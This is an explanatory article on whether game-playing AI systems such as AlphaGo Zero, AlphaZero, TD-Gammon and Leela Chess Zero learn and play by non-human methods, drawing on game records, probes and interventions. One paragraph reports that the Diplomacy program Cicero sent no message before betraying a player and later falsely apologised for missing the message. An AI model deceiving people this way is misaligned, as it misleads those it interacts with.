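# Non-human methods of mastery in machine learning systems

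## What a non-human route to mastery would be

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program learns a skill from examples or practice, without a programmer writing out the rules. Such programs have overtaken the best human players at chess and Go, and they now match experts at a growing range of other work. Their success does not show whether they play roughly as a strong human does, with more practice and fewer lapses, or depend on something that no human player has ever done.

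Mastery here means performance at or above that of expert humans across the ordinary range of a task. A route is both how a learner comes to perform a task and how it performs it. It includes the learner's training experience, the order in which it learns, its internal representations and its procedure.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that claims of mastery need a rigorous comparison of people and machines on the same task. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. Mastery must also hold across the task's "ordinary range". *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that identified malignant skin cancers in photographs but relied heavily on whether the picture contained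 a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths less often did. The program scored well by an unusual route, but it had not mastered the task, since it would presumably have failed at a clinic that put a ruler in every photograph.

### How the machines learn

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the final output moves closer to some target. The numbers that the units produce for a particular input, such as a chess position, are the network's internal activity. A representation is a pattern in that activity that encodes something about the input, for instance that a king is in check.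 No one writes down the procedure the network follows. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that automatic tuning of billions of weights makes it hard to see what a single weight is for or what procedure lies behind a decision.

The target can come from human examples, such as the moves in a collection of expert games. In reinforcement learning, it comes from reward. The system acts and receives a score (for winning a game, for example), and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against copies of itself, so it can produce millions of games without human players. Many game programs also use tree search, which works through the possible moves, the replies to each move, the replies to those, and so on, then compares the positions at the ends of the branches. A language model is a network trained to predict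 the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers usually then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning.

### What a system computes and how

The standard way to describe how two systems do the same thing differently comes from the study of vision. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register.

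The top level is what the cash register computes and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: the order of the goods should not change the total, buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level is how the register represents numbers and the algorithm, or definite series of steps, it uses to combine them. It might use Arabic numerals, start from the rightmost column and carry. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register with none of the same hardware.

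A representation, as Marr puts it, makes some information explicit and pushes the rest into the background. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals but hard to recognize in binary, and the reverse is true for powers of two. Multiplication is laborious in Roman numerals.

If a person and a program both win at Go, they share a description at the top level almost by definition, and we already know they differ at the bottom. The interesting question is how they compare at the middle level, the algorithm. The boundaries between levels are not fixed, though. Marr (1976) used four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), who apply the scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, warn that neural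 networks blur the line between algorithm and hardware.

Marr's levels describe a finished device. A route also has a history, and it has a public face, so five levels of difference are more useful here:

- Training experience is what the learner meets on the way. People learn Go from teachers, books and each other; a self-play program meets only its own games. The experience can leave marks on the finished skill. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 turns up more often in text.
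- Order of learning is which parts of the skill come first. Two learners can finish in the same place after quite different sequences.
- Representation is how the learner encodes the task. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, describes the classic evidence for chess players. Adriaan de Groot and others showed people a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters placed 20 to 24 pieces almost without error. With the pieces scattered at random, they did barely better than weak players. Simon concluded that masters store relations among pieces (this knight defends that pawn) and not a picture of 64 squares.
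- Procedure is the series of steps that leads from the encoded input to an answer. Bubble sort and merge sort, two of the examples in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), put a list into the same order by different steps.
- Visible strategy is what an observer gets to see, such as the moves, the design or the proof.

A system that learns in a non-human way does not necessarily end up using a non-human method. Self-play, for example, is a strange way to learn by human standards, but it could still produce a procedure that any club player would recognise.

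### Number scrabble

A children's game shows how far apart visible strategy and procedure can come. In number scrabble, two players take turns picking whole numbers from 1 to 9, and neither may take a number that has already gone. The first to hold three numbers that add up to exactly 15 wins. *A game for two*, a short mathematics column, gives a sample game and then lays the nine numbers out in a magic square:

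```
4  9  2
3  5  7
8  1  6
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. These eight lines are the only ways to pick three different numbers from 1 to 9 that sum to 15. So holding three numbers that sum to 15 is the same as holding three in a line, and number scrabble is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Mathematicians call two structures that match in this way isomorphic.

Here is the column's game, with both descriptions side by side.

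| Turn | Player | Picks | In sums | On the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 8 | Nothing to add yet | Bottom left |
| 2 | Bob | 4 | Nothing to add yet | Top left |
| 3 | Ann | 2 | 8 + 2 = 10, so 5 would win | Top right; one diagonal lacks only the centre |
| 4 | Bob | 5 | Stops Ann; 4 + 5 = 9, so 6 would win | Centre; the other diagonal lacks only the bottom right |
| 5 | Ann | 6 | Stops Bob; now 1 would win, and so would 7 | Bottom right; the bottom row and the right column each lack one cell |
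| 6 | Bob | 7 | Stops 2 + 6 + 7 | Closes the right column |
| 7 | Ann | 1 | 8 + 6 + 1 = 15 | Completes the bottom row |

Bob's mistake was the 4. After it Ann could force him to the centre and then make two threats at once.

Now suppose Ann has never heard of the magic square. She keeps a list of her numbers and Bob's, adds each player's numbers in pairs and subtracts each total from 15. If one of her own pairs leaves a free number, she takes it and wins. Otherwise, she takes a free number that would complete one of Bob's pairs. If there is none, she takes the first free number on a list she has memorised: 8, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, 3, 7, 9. She uses the same list to settle ties.

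Now suppose Carla plays in Ann's place. She never adds. She has the square on a card and marks it with crosses and noughts. She completes a line if she can, blocks one if she must, and otherwise works through the same list, reading it as a list of places (bottom left, top right, bottom right and so on). Carla will make the same moves as Ann in every game, against any opponent, because each sum that Ann looks for is a line that Carla looks for. Dev, who plays after Carla, neither adds nor looks for lines. He uses a book that lists every position that can arise, with Ann's move beside it.

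No record of games, however long, will separate these three players. Behaviour underdetermines the route because different procedures fit all the moves equally well. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could agree in everything they do and would do, yet differ so much in internal processing that one is intelligent and the other is not. One can accept that the processing could differ while doubting his conclusion about intelligence. Block also argued that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call friendly Martians unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms were quite different from ours. Likewise, a route to mastery is not inferior just because it is non-human.

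### Looking past the moves

However, behaviour also includes how players respond to a new rule. If the target changes from 15 to 16, players who were indistinguishable under the old rule can be told apart within a game or two. Ann subtracts from 16 instead and carries on, while Dev needs a new book. Carla's card no longer works, and rearranging its numbers would not help. Eight triples also add up to 16, but the centre of a grid must belong to four of them, and no number does.

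Response times can also help show how something is stored in memory. Simon gives the example of asking someone who has memorised the same square which number is to the right of 3, then which is just below 5, then which is diagonally up and to the right of 3. He expects the last answer to take much longer than the first. The delay would make sense if the person remembered the square as three lists, one per row, but not if they remembered it as a mental photograph.

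Errors are often the best clue to which algorithm a system uses. Marr observed that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and Tomaso Poggio devised an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it. They replaced it with one that fitted the experiments better, without changing their account of what the brain was computing.

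Researchers can also examine a neural network's internal activity with a probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen property from that activity. If a network played number scrabble perfectly, a researcher could record its activity over thousands of positions and train a probe to report whether the player to move can win at once. Success would not distinguish Ann's method from Carla's, since both involve recognising an immediate win. It would be better to probe for something that only one method computes along the way, such as the total of a pair. Even then, the probe would show only a correlation. Ku and colleagues stress that a pattern may be present in the activity without helping to produce the behaviour.

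Researchers can test whether the network uses what a probe finds by changing the internal activity and observing whether the output changes as predicted. If the network adds, then replacing the activity that encodes "my pair makes 14" with the activity for "my pair makes 10" should shift its choice from 1 to 5. If the choice doesn't change, either the probe found information the network doesn't use or the researcher changed the wrong activity.

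When both tests succeed, they support the claim that a trained system has a machine concept, meaning a distinction that it represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Naming such a concept is risky because the name can lead people to assume that the machine's category is the human one. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single unit that tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss this case in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* and expect the machine's category to differ from the human one in systematic ways.

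### Surprise, kind and reach

A system can produce a surprising strategy without using a non-human process, and it can use a non-human process without producing a surprising strategy. AlphaGo, a Go program, startled experts with its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Game records and expert opinion are enough to establish that kind of surprise, because it concerns visible strategy and is measured against what observers expected. A claim that the process was different concerns representation or procedure, so it needs the other kinds of evidence: characteristic errors, behaviour under changed rules, and probes backed by interventions. A familiar method can find a startling move by looking further ahead, and the skin-cancer program gave ordinary answers for a reason no dermatologist would accept.

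Two different processes can both be human, as Ann's and Carla's are. Simon gives the example of an economist who can find a market's equilibrium price by looking at where two curves cross or by solving two equations, and who gets the same knowledge "by completely different computational paths". A route is non-human only if it falls outside the range of routes that people take, and a researcher cannot judge this from one human subject or from what people say they do.

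A machine's method may differ from a human one in amount or in kind. The difference is one of amount if people using their own method, with more time, memory or practice, would end up where the machine did. It is one of kind if it remains when those resources are equal. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recommends three ways to make them more equal: put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on the people, and fit the task to each. It draws on studies of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the apparent difference from adults was partly one of motor control. A chimpanzee cannot speak English, but that might only be because it lacks the vocal tract, so researchers taught one sign language. It still failed to acquire the grammar,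 and the difference therefore remained when speech was not required.

The line between a difference of amount and a difference of kind is not perfectly sharp. Marr dismissed the complaint that brains work in parallel and computers one step at a time, because a serial machine can do anything a parallel one can, given more time. By the same reasoning, a person with a pencil and enough time could carry out any tree search or any network's arithmetic, but that would not make it a human method. The test is whether the steps and representations have counterparts in what people do. People consider a move and its likely reply, so examining a million such pairs is a difference of amount, while a representation that matches nothing in human play would be a difference of kind.

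The last distinction is whether people could come to understand the method. An unfamiliar method is one that people did not use but can learn once someone explains it, while an inaccessible method is one they could not understand even with a good explanation and ample time. Understanding takes more than following the steps. Researchers can already trace every multiplication in a network whose weights they hold, and, as Hewitt and colleagues note, nobody regards that as sufficient. A person who understands a method can use it on new cases without the machine. This is close to the computer scientist Donald Michie's standard of ultra-strong learning, which requires a machine to teach people what it learned so well that they outperform others who studied the data alone.

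One successful lesson is enough to show that a method was merely unfamiliar, not inaccessible to people. Hewitt and colleagues use the phrase "alien, but learnable" for chess ideas that grandmasters learned from a program. A failed lesson is much weaker evidence of inaccessibility, since the explanation may have been poor, the pupils badly chosen or the time too short. A case for inaccessibility would require repeated failures with capable pupils and good teaching, as well as a reason to think that no description of the method is short enough for a person to hold in mind.

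## What the game records show

A game leaves a complete record, so experts can compare each decision a program made with what they would have done. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, was the first learned program to change how experts played.

### Backgammon

Backgammon is a race decided partly by dice. A player can block the opponent's pieces, or "hit" a piece that stands alone and send it back to the start. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that estimated who would win from a given position. The network played both sides, scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the best estimate. After each move, training shifted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. The network's weights were random at first, so early games lasted hundreds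 or even thousands of turns, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play.

A network given only the number of pieces on each point reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. This matched Neurogammon, which Tesauro had earlier trained on recorded expert games. The versions that played champions relied more on human knowledge, because Tesauro also gave them hand-made inputs that encoded expert concepts. They lost narrowly, by 13 points over 51 games, then by 7 over 38, and finally by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

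For about 30 years, nearly every expert had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which meant leaving one piece alone on the 5 point, where the opponent might well hit it, in the hope of building a strong block there. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives many times with different dice. Moving one of the rearmost pieces forward a single point had better results than slotting. A few top players tried this move and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play.

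The evidence for a second discovery is weaker. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated a different play higher, although it went against traditional theory, and in the program's simulated games that play did better by nearly a tenth of a point. But TD-Gammon itself played those games, so a flaw in how it evaluates positions could have biased the result. Tesauro answers that simulations by weaker programs had proved reliable in most positions, which is reassuring, but less so than tournament wins by people.

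Kit Woolsey, another of the world's best players, analysed dozens of the program's games and didn't find it alien. He thought its judgement in vague positions was far better than his own, but its technique was worse in positions where a person could calculate the answer. In his view, it learned from experience "pretty much the same way" as people do, only with many more games and no emotional bias.

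### Move 37

AlphaGo drew a very different reaction when it beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects accounts from people who were involved. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Go players learn to play this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the team from DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, recalled that some players thought the operator had misplaced the stone. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the match paused, and the people there spent the next hour or two trying to work out the plan behind the move.

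Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of the move at 1 in 10,000. Text that the Barbican Centre published alongside a scene from a film about the match explains the figure as AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a player would choose the move. The estimate presumably came from a network that AlphaGo's developers had first trained to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo still chose the move because its search ahead and its evaluation of the resulting positions outweighed that low probability.

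Two games later, Lee Sedol played move 78, which helped him win his only game of the match. Google DeepMind also puts the odds of that move at 1 in 10,000. If a person can play a move that improbable, a move's improbability doesn't show that it came from a non-human process.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained

AlphaGo started from human games, so it is a poor test of what a learner finds by itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that began with random play. It was programmed with the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important.

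Its single network takes in the current board and the seven positions before it, and produces two outputs. One, *p*, is a probability for each possible move. The other, *v*, is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training then repeats the following cycle:

1. The program searches ahead from the current position in 1,600 short simulations. At every fork, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

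   U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

For each move, the search uses Q, the average forecast for the positions it has reached through that move; P, the probability the network first gave the move; N, the number of times it has tried the move; and a constant c. "Total visits" counts all the moves tried from that position. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there. The program chooses the first 30 moves of a game at random in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the first probabilities so that the search can try any move. When the game ends or a player resigns, the program records the winner as *z*, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖², where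 c is a separate constant. The first term shrinks as the forecast v approaches the real result, the second shrinks as the network's probabilities p approach π, the proportions in which the search visited the moves, and the third discourages large weights. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and it takes over generating games if it wins more than 55% of them.

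The search can correct the network. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from some position. Move A has P = 0.6, N = 80 and Q = 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Move B has P = 0.05, N = 4 and Q = 0.12, so it scores 0.12 + 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.22. The next simulation tries B, even though the network gave A twelve times the probability. If B continues to do well, it will collect more visits, training will raise the network's probability for it, and the next search will start from a better estimate.

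The program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, at roughly 0.4 seconds a move. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting player won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. That number comes from an early program, and self-play doesn't always require so many games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that a later program, KataGo, learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF OpenGo, which *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. The comparison counted evaluations by the network, so the saving in games could be different. If the same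 saving applied to games, 4.9 million would become 98,000, which a person playing ten a day could finish in about 27 years, within a human career.

### What it found, and when

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily for captures, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of influence, territory and which groups of stones can survive. By 70 hours, the games were balanced, with several fights at once.

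During training, the program found some of the corner sequences, called joseki, that professionals have refined over centuries. Silver and colleagues trace five of them and track which corner sequence the program used most at each stage. At 10 hours, it most often played a weak move. At 47 hours, it most often played an invasion at the 3-3 point, close to the corner, that is also common among professionals. It later dropped that version for a previously unknown variation. Silver told an interviewer that the program found all the human joseki before discarding some of them, a claim that goes well beyond the five in the published timeline.

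One difference from the order in which people learn Go is that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in training, which surprised its developers. Beginners learn them among their first lessons. A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board in which the fleeing stones are always one move from capture. It continues until the stones are captured at the edge or reach a friendly stone and escape.

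One plausible reason the program learned ladders late is that a person who has seen the pattern can trace it across the board by eye, while the program had to discover, position by position, that a stone on the far side would decide a fight dozens of moves later. If so, the delay reflects a real difference in method. However, the comparison is also between people who had teachers and a program that had none. Ladders come early in Go lessons partly because they are easy to explain, and nobody knows when people who had only the rules would have worked them out.

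TD-Gammon's order of learning looks more like a person's. It began with simple rules that applied equally in every position, such as avoiding lone pieces. It learned exceptions only after tens of thousands of games, for instance that holding the 7 point helps early in the game but becomes a liability near the end. Tesauro noticed that the early rules were exactly those a network can express as a weighted sum of what is on the board. This gives a mathematical reason for the order, but people may start with simple rules for a different reason.

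AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, learned chess through self-play and, like its predecessor, used no human games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it independently found all 12 of the openings that people play most in a large online database, and used each of them frequently during training.

### Was the strategy different in kind?

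Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but within the first 24 hours of self-play training, AlphaGo Zero beat the player that used it. The researchers inferred that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

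Their own figures can be used to test that inference. The last column gives the average squared error in predicting the winners of professional games, so lower is better.

| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, smaller network | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

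A network that had never seen a human game picked the professional's exact move about half the time, in a game that often allows more than 200 moves. It trailed the network that had studied human games by 5.3 percentage points. In the longer run the gap fell to 3.0 points. If self-play were leading steadily away from human play, one would expect the gap to grow. (The longer run also used a larger network, so it is unclear whether size or practice brought the two closer.)

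The remaining gap is also hard to interpret because one network learned to imitate people and the other learned to win. When a professional makes a mistake, an imitator scores a point by predicting it, while a stronger player loses a point by choosing a better move. A person who played just like today's professionals, but with fewer errors, would lose points for the same reason. It would help to know how often one top professional can predict another's move, but the comparison doesn't include that figure.

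The forecast errors weaken the inference further. Silver and colleagues write that the network trained on human games was better at predicting the results of professional games, but their table shows the reverse. If the table is right, the network trained by self-play predicted the results of human games better than the one trained on human games, which would be odd if it had learned an entirely foreign way of evaluating positions. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers gave forecasting very little weight when they trained the network on human games.

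The new joseki show that AlphaGo Zero's visible strategy departed from human practice in places. The prediction scores add little evidence of this and can't establish a difference in kind.

### Partners and several players

In a contest with one winner and one loser, such as Go or two-player poker, a sound enough strategy works whatever the opponent's habits. In 2017 the program Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player poker, partly through "overbets", bets far larger than the money already in the pot. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Noam Brown, one of Libratus's developers, recalls that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and all of it. Libratus would sometimes bet everything it had on a pot of one or two hundred dollars. Strong players had neglected such bets because they associated them with bad players.

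Two years later a related program, Pluribus, defeated professionals at a six-player table. In DW's *No human could do that* (2022), Pluribus's opponents say that no human would ever bet like that, and one compares it to an alien. Eng Lim Goh, an executive at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, told DW that its play was so alien because it had learned from trillions of practice games. But by then professionals had begun to copy Libratus's overbets, which Brown says have become much more popular in high-stakes games.

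Cooperation is harder for self-play, because a strategy that suits a copy of the same program may be useless with anyone else. In the card game Hanabi, partners can see each other's cards but not their own, and have to pass information through a limited supply of hints. Two copies of a program might come to treat a hint about red cards as an instruction to discard the oldest card. This works between the copies, but a human partner will take the hint to be about red cards and won't know to discard the oldest one.

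Hengyuan Hu and colleagues tackled this problem in *Other-Play* (2020). Their training method shuffles interchangeable features of the game, such as the colours, differently for each partner, so that arbitrary codes stop working. In preliminary tests, programs trained this way scored higher with human partners than programs trained by ordinary self-play. The arbitrary codes are unfamiliar to people but simple, and anyone could learn the red-card rule in a few seconds if the program could explain it.

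A similar problem arose in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers form and break alliances. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program without any human games. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with that of programs trained first on human data. For their next program, Diplodocus (2022), they used human games and trained the program to stay close to human play.

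Diplodocus surprised Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop a sister program called Cicero. In comments that Dharna and colleagues publish, he says it played Germany, traditionally a land power, with a fleet that was little use for defence. The plan depended on France not attacking, and most French players didn't, because a naval Germany seemed harmless to them. In another game it played England, gave up its entire homeland, and later took it back.

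Dharna and colleagues attribute these gambles to reinforcement learning, which favours the highest average result, whereas experienced people tend to protect themselves against the worst one. Zijlstra, for example, now copies some of the program's ideas but not its German opening, although he suspects it would raise his average score. He understands the method, but he dislikes the thought of throwing away a game that he would otherwise do well in.

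### Perfect play without learning

Computers can play some endgames perfectly without training. For chess, a program lists every position with a handful of pieces and marks those in which the game is over. It then works backwards, labelling a position won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until no more labels change, counts the remaining positions as draws, and plays by looking up the results.

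Chess tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins in them take hundreds of moves. A table can't cover the whole of a large game. Backgammon, for example, has more than 10^20 positions by Tesauro's estimate. A chess table is a larger version of the book that Dev used for number scrabble. It contains no concept of what makes a position good, but its moves can baffle a grandmaster as thoroughly as move 37 did.

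### What surprise measures

A move can surprise people because their expectations are wrong or out of date. Tesauro notes that, in the 20 years before he wrote, backgammon experts had rejected many beliefs they once held almost unanimously. Slotting and small bets were similar habits that experts dropped once they saw something better. Silver says that the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. All of these methods were unfamiliar at first, but human players could learn them.

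The opposite error is also possible, because a move can look ordinary and have a very unusual origin. Cicero, the sister program to Diplodocus, negotiated in written English and generally didn't lie about its plans. When it was about to betray another player, a filter rejected all its honest draft messages because sending them would have hurt its position, so it sent nothing. In the next round it often apologised for not seeing the other player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes it did so because people in its training data often wrote this after a silence. The other players usually took the silence for an honest mistake.

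A game record also doesn't show which part of a program chose a move. AlphaGo Zero's network could play by itself, picking whichever move it gave the highest probability. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the network alone rated 3,055. With search added, the rating rose to 5,185. A brilliant move in one of its games may have been the network's top choice before any search, which would be something like intuition about shape. It may instead have emerged only after hundreds of simulations, which would be something like very patient calculation. The record would be the same in either case.

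AI systems have long surpassed the best humans at games, as Dharna and colleagues wrote in 2026, although researchers have since found a flaw that lets amateurs beat strong Go programs. Strong programs have become easy to obtain. *Learning to Play* lists several free versions of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero designs, including Tencent's PhoenixGo, which comes with a trained network. Researchers can therefore examine the network directly to study how such a program chooses its moves.

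## What has been found inside game-playing networks

Chess suits this kind of study because players have spent centuries developing concepts to describe what matters on the board, and programmers have turned many of those concepts into formulas. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used such formulas to test whether AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, represented anything a chess player would recognise. They studied its neural network without the tree search.

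### How a probe reads king safety

King safety means how well a king is protected from attack. Version 8 of Stockfish, a leading chess program, contained a formula that scored it. To train a probe for king safety, McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 positions from recorded human games and used the formula to give each one a score, c. They then ran AlphaZero's network on the same positions and recorded its activity, z, after one chosen layer. The probe multiplies each number in z by a weight and adds up the results, so its estimate is w·z + b. Training chooses w and b to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over the positions:

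(w·z + b − c)² + λ|w|

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights and pushes many weights to zero, so the probe uses fewer of the numbers in z. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed.

The researchers then scored the probe on 30,000 other positions using r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a king is in check, they instead used the share of correct answers, rescaled so that tossing a coin would score zero. They trained a fresh probe for every concept, layer and stage of training.

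A probe's high score is weak evidence that the network has learned a concept. The network's input already lists every piece on the board, so a probe for material (the total value of each side's pieces) could do well by counting the pieces. An untrained network can also help a probe, because some of the many ways it combines the input will be useful by chance. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input, on the network before training, and on random labels. Only the improvement over these controls is evidence that AlphaZero learned something.

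### What AlphaZero represented, and when

Many concepts were hard to read from the raw input or the untrained network, and remained so for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps. They then quickly became easier to read. Within the trained network, concepts became easier to read over the early layers, and this improvement typically levelled off by the tenth of 20. One exception was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, a concept that requires looking one move ahead, which kept becoming easier to read through to the last layer.

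To find out which human concepts bear on how AlphaZero judges a position, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's forecast of the result from a handful of them, and tracked each concept's weight during training. Material and space mattered after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) mattered only after 8,000 steps, and did not matter substantially until 32,000. When the researchers used piece counts alone, the relative values of the pieces settled close to the conventional ones after 128,000 steps.

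Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, examined games between versions from different stages of training before he saw any of these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it valued the pieces accurately, and that the version at 64,000 steps won mainly because it assessed king safety better. Human beginners also learn the values of the pieces early, so this order looks more familiar than that of AlphaGo Zero, which learned ladders late.

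The history of AlphaZero's openings looks less human. McGrath and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely AlphaZero spread probability across first moves. An entropy of *n* bits is the same spread as 2ⁿ equally likely moves.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, over training | 4.32 bits (20 moves) | 2.86 bits (about 7 moves) |
| Human games, over history | 0.33 bits for 1400–1800 (about 1.3 moves) | 1.87 bits at the end of the 20th century (about 3.7 moves) |

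AlphaZero began by choosing among all of White's first moves and then narrowed its choices, while people began with one favourite, moving the king's pawn two squares, and branched out. But White has only 20 legal first moves, so the entropy of the choice can't exceed 4.32 bits, and a learner that starts at random starts near that maximum and can only become less varied. McGrath and colleagues add that the human records come from relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

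Chance also affects which moves AlphaZero prefers. The researchers trained it four times and looked at the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which many experts think two of Black's replies are equally good. Two of the runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the remaining two strongly preferred the second reply. If runs of the same program can differ this much, a difference between one run and human players is weak evidence that the program plays in a fundamentally different way.

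### Looking ahead without a search

King safety and material are concepts that a network can represent. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for evidence of the procedure a network uses to choose moves. It examines Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, also with the tree search removed. The network alone still rated above 2,600 on Lichess, an online chess server, although it chooses each move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

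Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads copy information between squares. Researchers can therefore ask which square holds the information a decision depends on.

To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, the team took 900,000 Lichess puzzles, discarded those that a weaker network could solve, and kept those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela picked the knight move only because it resembled other good moves, its internal activity for h4 should not be unusual.

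The researchers tested this by making a slightly altered copy of each position, in which the best move was different, and running the network on both. Then they copied the activity for a single square, at a single layer, from the altered run into the original one. At layer 10, doing this for the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had altered, cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

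One attention head in the twelfth layer appeared to carry information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set the number controlling that link to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, and they counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Stopping the heads that match the later move from carrying information out of its landing square had a similarly large effect in 60% of the longer puzzles.

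Given the first move's landing square, a probe on the trained network predicted the later move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer puzzles. Chess programmers count each side's turn separately, so the rook move in the example is the third move. Cruz found signs of the fifth move and weak signs of the seventh. In 609 further puzzles, the network gave substantial probability to each of two good first moves. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, which is expected if the later moves help determine the choice between the two lines.

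This is evidence that the network's procedure is partly human-like. Someone solving the puzzle might think "knight there, pawn takes, rook mates", and would drop the knight move if the mate didn't work. The network's procedure has a counterpart to this reasoning, since it represents the rook's later move and its choice of the knight move depends on that representation. Looking ahead isn't uniquely human, though. Ordinary chess programs do it too, and this network learned by predicting the results of tree searches by an earlier version.

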